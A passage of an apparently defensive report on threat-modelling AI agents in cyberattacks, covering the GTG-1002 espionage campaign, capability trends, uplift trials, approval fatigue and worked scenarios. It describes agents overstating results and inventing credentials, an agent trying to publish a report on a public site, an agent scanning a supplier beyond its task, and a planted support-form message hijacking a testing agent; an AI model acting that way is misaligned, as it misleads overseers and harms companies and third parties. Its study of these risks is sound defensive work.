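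Results from tests without defenders therefore probably overstate what persistence achieves against a well-monitored company. AISI has acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and any penalty for triggering alerts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that a later, harder network had automated protection on its machines but still no security team to respond. Many real companies don't watch their networks closely either, and for them the 72% may be more accurate than the 16%.

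Newer models seem better at carrying an attack through. The testing company Irregular runs complete attack workflows that require planning, adaptation and recovery from intermediate failures. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on these workflows of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The score combines recovery with planning and basic skill, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from recovery.

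### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run largely by its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

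The attackers built a harness around Claude Code that gave it access to ordinary open-source security-testing tools. Once an operator entered a target, the harness divided the attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate Claude agents, tracked progress, and moved the work from one phase to the next. It pursued several targets at once and could resume work over several days. The agents did their tasks without seeing the overall purpose, because each task looked legitimate in isolation and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

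Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, by its estimate, stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. They approved the move from surveying a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, an intrusion took one to four hours of agent work and two to ten minutes of human work. In another, a database theft took the agents two to six hours and people five to twenty minutes.

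On the scale above, this attack is level 2, with hours of running time between approvals and several copies of the agent. Anthropic believed it was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. Even at this level, one operator could supervise a lot of work, because each target needed only a few minutes of approval. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

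The 80–90% figure is an estimate that Anthropic inferred from the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. In the two examples, people account for only about 3–5% of the working time if low estimates are paired with low and high with high. However, the 80–90% figure apparently excludes the work of building the harness, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive". He also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Agents can run at any hour, so the need for human approval probably kept them to that schedule.

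The agents' mistakes limited what they could do alone. They often overstated their findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work or by presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Such errors are the unnoticed failures from the retry calculation. The approvals therefore also let a person catch an error at one stage before the next stage depends on it.

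Outside researchers doubted much of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognise an attack. He also said the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had intervened.

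In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asks why a model would do what attackers want 90% of the time when it obstructs everyone else. The article also questions how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned the motive in a reply to a US senator, saying that people who want "regulatory capture" were manipulating the senator. The Stack quotes the reply in *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

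Easterly's objection is the most serious of these, because the estimate of how much work the agent did rests on data that only Anthropic holds. The use of old tools is not evidence against autonomy, because an agent can run them without help. The way the attackers disguised the tasks at least partly answers Tentler's question. The low success rate affects how much harm the campaign did, but an attacker who saves the labour of nine people can tolerate many failures.

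*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis also from Anthropic, found that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. Dozens of attackers rated a medium risk used about as many, but GTG-1002 stood out for how it linked them through an agent. MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry for the campaign, but it is weak confirmation because it closely follows Anthropic's account.

An evaluator can reasonably use GTG-1002 as an example of level 2 misuse without relying on the exact percentage, but shouldn't treat it as an upper limit. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models took over a hardened simulated network without human help. Ars Technica's 2025 statement that automating a complex chain of tasks with so little human involvement "remains elusive" now looks out of date. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*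 (2026) also mentions newer, real AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

### How long a task models can complete

AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application, and calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

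In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, a 16-minute horizon would take almost two years to reach eight hours. But by the following spring, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

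AISI attaches several warnings to these figures:

- Experts were timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates.
- The longest task is 12 hours, so the newest models are at the limit of what the tests can measure.
- AISI fitted the trend to a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them only moves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.
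- Each attempt has a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which understates what models can do.

Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI also says it could not tell whether the two newer models reflected a faster trend or a single jump.

Separate results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, give some support to the trend. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from them, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's more recent evidence comes from whole simulated networks, which don't yield a doubling time. In December 2026, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence of a slowdown. The 4.7-month figure is therefore better treated as a record of progress up to early 2026 than as a forecast.

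### Task length and autonomy in deployment

AISI says that it uses time horizons partly because they offer "a measure of AI autonomy". A time horizon describes a model under test conditions, while an autonomy level describes a particular agent in use. The two are related, since a model that loses track of its task after 16 minutes can't do a day's work unattended, but either can be high while the other is low. If an administrator requires approval for every command, a model with a 12-hour horizon is a level 1 agent. If she leaves a much weaker model running all weekend with full permissions, that agent is at level 3, and its weakness makes an accident more likely.

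A time horizon is also measured in the hours a human expert would need, so it doesn't show how long the agent will run. A model may finish an expert's eight-hour task in far less time, or take longer. Help Net Security reports that on AISI's hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6, although both reached the same goal. How long an agent might work before anyone checks on it depends on the harness and the staff rota.

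The 80% threshold suits some threats better than others. A company that uses an agent to maintain its servers couldn't tolerate it failing one time in five. A criminal with a thousand targets might accept succeeding one time in twenty, so he could use the same model on much longer tasks than its 80% horizon suggests. But if his attack requires five tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success and no retries, he completes all five only about a third of the time.

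An evaluator can still use the time horizon to judge which levels are realistic. In a misuse scenario, the attacker builds the harness, so the evaluator can reasonably assume the attacker will choose as much autonomy as the model can sustain, and should make a new estimate for each new model. For a company's own agent, the level depends on settings the company controls, and it can change at any time if someone gets tired of approving actions and loosens those settings.

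## Identifying the people who direct, help, approve or are deceived by the agent

An autonomy rating shows how often an agent needs a person, but not who that person is or what they want. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the people who approved each new stage of the attack were the attackers. The evaluator therefore also lists the human collaborators, the people whose actions the agent's effect depends on. They may direct the agent, help it, approve its actions, or act because it deceived them.

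### Seven roles

| Role | What the person adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Intent, and often access | A thief with a stolen password who wants customer records |
| Operator | The task, the tools and the permissions | The administrator who asks an agent to update a server |
| Expert helper | Knowledge when the agent gets stuck | A friend who works out why the thief's agent keeps failing |
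| Approver | Consent to the next action | The salesperson who checks outgoing email |
| Insider | Credentials and knowledge of the company | An employee who can log in to the database |
| Persuaded outsider | An action the agent can't take itself | A help-desk worker who resets a password at the agent's request |
| Defender | Detection and interruption | An analyst who notices strange logins and closes the account |

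The list also includes the defender, though not as a collaborator, because an agent that succeeds on an unmonitored network may fail when someone is watching.

One person can have several roles. In misuse, for example, the attacker is also the operator and usually the approver.

The Frontier Model Forum divides people differently, into developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users. This division helps in deciding who can fix a weakness. For example, a user can narrow an agent's permissions, but only the developer can retrain the model. However, the division has no category for a criminal who builds his own harness.

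The expert helper matters because agents get stuck. If an agent needs expert help every few hours, only people who know an expert can use it for a serious attack. Test reports should therefore describe any help the testers gave. Anyone could restart a frozen program, but if a tester suggests a different way into the network, the result partly measures the tester's skill.

An agent can get around a limit on its permissions by persuading an outsider to act for it. For example, an agent that can't reset passwords can still write to the help desk and ask for a reset. The tool inventory won't show this route, because the permission belongs to the help-desk worker. An agent under test has already pressured a software maintainer, so the risk is not purely theoretical.

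### Five levels of attacker

Attackers vary widely in skill and resources. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues ranked them in five levels of "operational capacity" in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the non-profit research organisation RAND. The report is about protecting AI models from theft, but other researchers have since used the levels for other threats.

| Level | Description | Example |
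|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | A hobbyist trying out a published hacking tool |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | A lone criminal looking for poorly protected companies |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A world-renowned criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Routine espionage by a state-sponsored group |
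| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | One of the handful of operations a leading state cares about most |

The levels describe individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even they rarely mount an OC5 operation. For example, an evaluator who looked only at GTG-1002's alleged state sponsor would rate it OC4, but its reliance on ordinary open-source tools suggests a lower level.

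Each of RAND's OC levels combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. An agent can supply expertise and labour, but it doesn't give an amateur money or physical access. An amateur with a good agent is therefore not simply an OC2 attacker, and the threat model should list which of these resources the agent supplies. Insiders, such as disgruntled employees, may gain the most, because they already have access and an agent could supply the hacking skills they lack. RAND puts insiders at OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, not because they know how to hack.

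Even attackers at the lowest level, OC1, can exploit people's mistakes. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how attackers might steal research secrets from AI companies, and the experts rated methods that work through people as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. An evaluator shouldn't leave the persuaded outsider out of a scenario just because the attacker is an amateur.

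### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is the increase in an actor's success, speed, volume or reach that comes from using AI, against a stated baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish three kinds:

- efficacy uplift, a higher chance that an attack succeeds
- volume uplift, a larger number of attacks
- target uplift, the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims

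A novice mostly needs efficacy uplift. An agent's skill might help a novice succeed in one attempt in ten instead of one in a hundred. A skilled gang might already succeed often enough but lack staff, and an agent could let it run 500 attacks a year instead of 50. With these invented figures, either change multiplies the number of successful attacks by ten. A capable group that could previously break into small clinics might use an agent to reach a large hospital. The number of successes might stay the same, but each one would do more harm.

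The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, found that its members' capability thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't cover how highly skilled groups might use AI. It also doesn't say how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one highly skilled group.

Little evidence supports giving novices this priority. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, and in Anthropic's own data, attackers' skill is only weakly linked to the risk they pose. The nine models rely on estimates from experts and from language models simulating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

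### Trials with and without AI

To measure uplift directly, researchers give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Few recent trials have done this in offensive security. Meta's CyberSecEval 3 trial dates from 2024 and used a model that is now long out of date. The main recent trial is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that AISI commissioned.

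Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of steps making up a complete attack. The tasks included network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the rest worked without AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

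RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests they are probably wide. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. A difference between two groups of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so the true effect for novices could be anywhere from around zero to nearly 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, with a margin of about 30 points. The trial therefore doesn't establish that novices gain more, but it doesn't rule out a large gain either.

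Novices gained most with AI on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they exclude people who didn't finish. The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups, so a model with weaker safeguards might have helped more.

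RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the earlier trial, nearly all the people given eight hours and a chatbot had failed the harder challenges. The agent no longer needed an expert helper on these challenges, since the prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge and the researchers stepped in only to work around processes that had hung.

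The June result makes the earlier trial a poor guide to current misuse, but the June study did not test novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves, and there was no comparison group. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would still struggle to install Claude Code. A novice might also not notice when an agent wrongly reports success. In at least one run, the model built on progress that a different model had left behind on the target.

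Results from a hacking contest suggest that AI agents help experts more than novices. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams did not. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. However, teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Hack The Box, which organised the contest and sells security training, concludes that companies need to build "AI-fluent teams".

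The effect may also depend on the task. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) studied people working out what a program does without its source code. With AI, novices understood programs about as well as experts did. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because it raised false alarms that hurt people's performance.

Other recent studies of attackers have no comparison group without AI, or very few participants. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 contestants for 24 hours, all of whom had an AI assistant. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single undergraduate with no hacking experience and compared the student's results with benchmarks from a national contest.

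AI can also help defenders. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) reports a study of 58 people in which AI reduced false alarms among the 34 who judged suspicious emails and reduced missed attacks among the 24 who looked for intrusions. An estimate that counts only how much AI helps attackers may therefore exaggerate the overall change in risk.

There seems to be no published trial in which novices direct a current agent against a defended network. None of these studies measures volume or target uplift among real attackers, and a trial that did would be hard to run because it would need criminals to take part. Until better evidence appears, it is safer to assume that a novice can get about as far as the agent can alone.

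### How carefully people check

A company that runs its own agent often relies on an approver to catch hijacking and mistakes, but approvers often miss dangerous requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The 97% figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe. In a separate, more informative experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it (95% interval about 12% to 16%).

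Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though some testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome too, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automatic review, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

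Fatigue can't explain every mistaken approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action faced only 18 requests each, yet they allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task.

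Another group in the study set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid whole categories of action, such as spending money. They each answered about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of unauthorised actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually approved when asked. Fewer requests don't guarantee more careful answers. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only.

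Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages. Nobody had asked for the phone call, though many travellers might welcome it. An operator who understands an extra action and agrees to it has widened the agent's scope, so the number of approvals alone doesn't show how many were mistakes.

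Users have more trouble checking an agent's actions when approval requests are unclear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A short command can look routine but run a script the user has never read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do.

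Yan's requests described every action in plain language, so clearer wording can help only to a limited extent. People can also miss faults when they check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. When they missed the defects, they were often highly confident because their checks were too general or they misread the evidence.

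Judging by Anthropic's 39% figure, people scrutinize plans more than single commands, so a company may do better to require approval for a few important steps than for dozens of small ones. But a person who approves a sensible plan may not see an instruction that a hijacker plants while the agent is carrying it out, so irreversible actions still need separate approval.

### Approval on each route to harm

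If the sales assistant needs a salesperson's approval before sending mail, the salesperson can stop a hijacker who tells it to forward contracts. She sees that she doesn't know the recipient and refuses, and she also learns of the attempt.

But if she catches only 13.6% of such requests, an attack that needs one approval gets past her 86% of the time. An attack that needs three still succeeds about 65% of the time, assuming she has an independent chance to catch it at each approval. If she is tired and catches only 5%, even an attack that needs three approvals succeeds 86% of the time.

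Approval can stop a scope violation in the same way. The web-server agent asks to delete the backups because the disk is full, and the administrator refuses. The agent may then look for another way to finish the job, as practitioners describe in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), so she needs to tell it what she objects to as well as rejecting the command. In a real example from Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automatic review blocked the attempt. A careful person could also have blocked it, though probably not after a long session of approving requests.

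Suppose a thief sets up his own agent to steal customer records. When the agent finds a working password, it asks him for permission to use it, and he agrees. The approval step works as designed, but it protects no one because the thief is the approver. It may even improve the attack by letting him catch the agent's mistakes, as the GTG-1002 operators did. He can also remove the step if it becomes a nuisance, because he controls the harness.

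Protection from the thief has to come from people he doesn't control. The model's developer can close his account or train the model to refuse his requests, and the target's defenders can detect him. If an employee misuses the company's own agent, the company can also require a colleague to approve sensitive actions. This may stop the employee if the colleague reads the request and isn't involved, but not if the employee can approve the agent's requests himself.

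## Combining permissions, autonomy and people into threat scenarios

An approval step can stop a hijacker but do nothing about a thief, even when the agent and its tools are the same. The evaluator therefore has to consider permissions, autonomy and people together when writing threat scenarios.

Suppose the company with the sales assistant also gives its security team an agent that tests the company's own servers. The agent scans a server for weaknesses and, if its permissions allow, tries to break in to confirm them. Its ordinary work looks like an attack, so it is harder to tell when something has gone wrong.

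### From assumptions to the AI's contribution

In its February 2026 report on advanced cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum describes how to build a threat scenario. The steps are for developers worried about deliberate misuse, but with a few changes they also suit a company that runs its own agent.

The evaluator starts by writing down assumptions. The Forum wants these to cover the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, how capable the attackers are, and which weaknesses and intentions are in scope. For the security-testing agent, the company might assume that:

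- the lab where the agent practises has no connection to the live servers or the internet, and contains only files the company wrote
- the account that starts the agent also receives its approval requests
- the scanning tool accepts any address on the internet
- attackers are amateurs or lone professionals (OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale)

Published assumptions don't always suit a particular company. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that the infrastructure around them works as designed. This is reasonable in a study of agents, but a company that copied the second assumption would never check whether its lab is sealed. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, from the body that sets web standards, also has authors record the responsibilities they leave to others and the risk that remains. If the company relies on the model's developer to notice a stolen account, for example, it should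 write that down.

The next step is to identify severe outcomes. The Forum suggests studying past disasters such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya, two pieces of malware that spread widely, consulting experts, and holding workshops. For this company, the worst outcomes are probably the theft of its customer records, a long outage of its ordering system, and damage to another firm's computers. Starting from outcomes keeps the work manageable, because an agent can misuse almost any command but most misuses cause no serious loss. Meta also starts from catastrophic outcomes in its scaling framework for advanced AI. Meta requires validated safeguards if a model would substantially contribute to one of the threat scenarios it has identified. However, an evaluator who looks only for disasters may miss small losses that happen every week.

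For each outcome, the evaluator names an actor and writes out the attack chain. The Forum's scenarios specify the threat actor, the vulnerabilities exploited, the techniques, the kill chain stages and the estimated impact. A company should add the agent's permissions and autonomy to these. It should also allow for scenarios with no hostile actor, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) leaves out of its definition of a threat scenario.

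Finally, the evaluator identifies where the AI contributes. The Forum asks at which stages AI help would be necessary or significantly advantageous, and compares models with "other available baseline resources". For a company's agent, the comparison must include permissions as well as skill, because a thief may gain more from the agent's password than from its knowledge of hacking. The Forum also recommends linking scenarios to specific tests and updating them as new information arrives.

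### Environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, use a different breakdown called E-T-C analysis. It divides a scenario into the deployment environment (the conditions in which the AI operates), the threat source (who or what causes the harm) and the enabling capability (what the AI must be able to do).

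Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the analysis to set red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a red line means suspending its development or deployment.

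E-T-C is useful because a threat scenario needs all three parts, so removing any one of them prevents it. A company can't choose its attackers and usually can't remove a skill from a model it rents, but it can change the environment.

The environment can also greatly affect what a model achieves. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, a summary of a later edition, reports results from PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.59 when it had to exploit a single vulnerability, 0.37 when it first had to find the vulnerable machines among harmless ones, and 0.13 when the attack had several linked stages. These scores are out of date, since newer models have taken over whole simulated networks, but evaluators can still learn a lot by testing the same model in different environments.

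In the 2025 report's cyber chapter, "environment" mostly means the attacker's resources, such as anonymous criminal servers, a network of more than 50 hijacked machines, or a state's isolated computers. In the capture-the-flag tests, where a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the environment is a sandbox with hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. The threat source is a "semi-knowledgeable malicious actor". These descriptions leave out how well the victim defends itself and who approves the agent's actions, which a company would need to know.

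The cyber chapter of AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also covers only malicious people as threat sources. Elsewhere, the framework lists human error and model misjudgment as sources of accidents, and a model's tendency to undermine control as a source of loss of control. Most scope violations would count as misjudgment. Hijacking is harder to classify because the person with harmful intent isn't the person running the agent, and a single entry for the threat source can hide that difference.

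Goel describes the agent itself in more detail, as

A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment in which it executes them, and P its authority and privileges. (E and T mean different things here than in E-T-C.) Risk arises when P is greater than the task requires and spreads through T. This covers permissions well, but it has no term for people or autonomy.

### Thirty-six combinations

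The security-testing agent can run with any of three sets of permissions:

- scan only: it can probe any address and read the replies, but it can't log in or break in
- exploit in a lab: it can break into copies of the company's servers on a sealed network
- valid credentials in production: it can also log in to the live servers as an administrator

The agent may need approval for each step or for each new target, or it may run unattended overnight. A scenario can involve an authorised expert, a novice with a stolen account, an outsider who plants text, or nobody hostile. With the three permission options, this gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations.

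*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses a similar grid that crosses the ways risk can enter an agent's work with the harms that can follow. It uses the grid to design tests, without making a claim about every cell. The 36 combinations are best treated the same way, since many are impossible or duplicate others.

If the authorised expert is honest, that case is the same as "nobody hostile", because somebody has to start the agent. Merging the two removes nine combinations. A dishonest expert would be an insider, but someone who already has the skills and the production password gains little from the agent except speed, so the company can cover him in its ordinary plans for insiders.

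The outsider can't plant text in the lab, because the lab is sealed and contains only the company's own files. That removes three more combinations. The novice receives the approval requests himself and can agree to all of them, so his three autonomy settings are equivalent under each set of permissions, which removes another six.

An honest mistake in the lab can ruin a copy of a server, but the company can quickly rebuild it. These three combinations are possible but lead to no severe outcome, so the company can drop them as long as the lab stays sealed. It should be more careful about dropping the case of a novice in the lab, who could have the agent develop a working attack on the copy and then use it on the real server himself.

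Fifteen combinations remain:

| People | Scan only | Exploit in a lab | Production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised expert | Merged with "nobody hostile" | Merged with "nobody hostile" | Merged with "nobody hostile" |
| Novice with a stolen account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outsider who plants text | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody hostile | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The evaluator should record the reason for removing each combination, because the reasons depend on assumptions that may change. If the lab starts downloading software from the internet, an outsider can plant text in that software, and three combinations must be added back. If the company sends approval requests to a colleague of the account's owner, the novice's autonomy setting matters again, and six must be added back.

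### Three scenarios written out

One misuse scenario combines a novice, production credentials and an unattended agent. The novice buys a stolen login for the agent from a criminal forum and signs in on a Friday night. He asks the agent to find the customer database and copy it to storage he controls. The agent logs in to the live servers and copies the records, and by Monday he has put them up for sale.

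Without the agent, the novice could buy a stolen server password and search for the records by hand with advice from a public chat model, but he would probably be slower and make more mistakes. The agent gives him skill, and its account gives him access to production through a password he never sees. Goel describes a similar danger in an assistant for a company's developers, where an attacker who takes over one user's account can reach everything the assistant can.

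The stolen account also disguises the novice. The GTG-1002 attackers had to pretend that they worked for security firms, but his account really does belong to a security team. The company's defenders may ignore the alarms because this agent sets them off every week. Afterwards, the log shows only that an employee ran a test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate threat, audit failure, in which nobody can trace an action to the human sponsor, policy and decision behind it.

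In one hijacking scenario, the attacker is an outsider, and the agent has production credentials but needs approval for each target. The outsider submits a message through the support form on the company's website, and the web server stores it. The message contains instructions for any testing agent to create an administrator account with a password the outsider has chosen. A member of the security team later approves the web server as a target. The agent reads the message during the test and creates the account, and the outsider then logs in and takes control of the server.

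The agent never leaves the target that the employee approved, so nobody sees a second approval request. Without the agent, the message in the database would have been harmless, and the outsider would have had to find a weakness in the server himself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends treating a model's output as an input to the decision about what the model may do, not as the decision itself. Here, the harness could refuse to create any administrator account during a test, however convincing the agent's reason.

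A scope violation can occur with an honest expert, scan-only permissions and an unattended agent. For example, the expert asks the agent to scan all the company's servers overnight. The agent finds that the company's website depends on a payment supplier's server and adds that server to its list, because the results would otherwise look incomplete. The supplier's server is old and slow to respond, so the agent repeats the scan with more requests until the server stops working, and the supplier can't take payments until morning.

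A conventional scanning program would have scanned only the addresses the expert typed in. Here the agent chose a subgoal itself, and that choice caused the damage without the agent breaking into anything.

### How the settings interact

Taking away the production credentials rules out seven of the fifteen combinations, whatever the agent's level of autonomy. Neither the novice nor the planted text can then make the agent log in to a live server. The overnight scan of the supplier is still possible because it never used those credentials. Weaker forms of the other two scenarios also remain. The novice can still get a list of the company's weaknesses, and the outsider can still plant text that makes the agent leave a weakness out of its report.

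The value of supervision also depends on permissions. Suppose the agent takes one action a minute for ten hours each night, and one action in 1,000 causes damage. It will then do damage 0.6 times a night on average. If each accident costs $50 in the lab and $20,000 in production, the expected cost is $30 a night in the lab and $12,000 in production. A person who approves every action but lets 40% of the damaging ones through, roughly the share of out-of-scope actions that Yan's participants allowed, would save an expected $18 a night in the lab and $7,200 in production. Apart from the 40%, these numbers are invented. With these savings, paying someone to supervise all night might be worthwhile in production but not in the lab.

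Scanning is less powerful than logging in, but a scanning tool that accepts any address can also reach systems outside the company. An agent with such a tool may therefore need closer supervision than one breaking into servers in a sealed lab. If the harness enforced a list of permitted addresses, it would prevent the damage to the supplier even if nobody was awake.

Whether an approver helps depends on what they see. Requiring approval for each target would probably have protected the supplier, because the expert would have seen an address that didn't belong to the company. It didn't stop the hijacking, because the harmful step was on a target the company had already approved. Requiring approval for each step wouldn't have stopped the novice. It would have let the employee see the new administrator account, but she might have taken it for a normal part of the test.

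A company might want a second agent to approve requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that this gives weaker guarantees than having separate people act and review, because a second reviewer is useful only if the two have different context and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a harmful request only 16% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 40%. Two agents built on the same model are likely to be closer to the second case, especially if both read the planted text.

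### Common faults in scenarios

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 systems for controlling what users allow their agents to do, and six of them had no stated threat model. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a permission system is meant to stop hijackers, accidents or both.

Many existing scenarios lack a baseline. A typical example is "the agent could help an attacker find weaknesses", with no comparison to a free scanning program, which could also help. The right comparison depends on what the AI does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the update to Shanghai AI Lab's report, separates "uplift", where AI assists a human attacker, from "autonomy", where it carries out the attack from start to finish. The natural baseline for uplift is the same person without the AI, and for autonomy it is the team that would otherwise have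 done the work.

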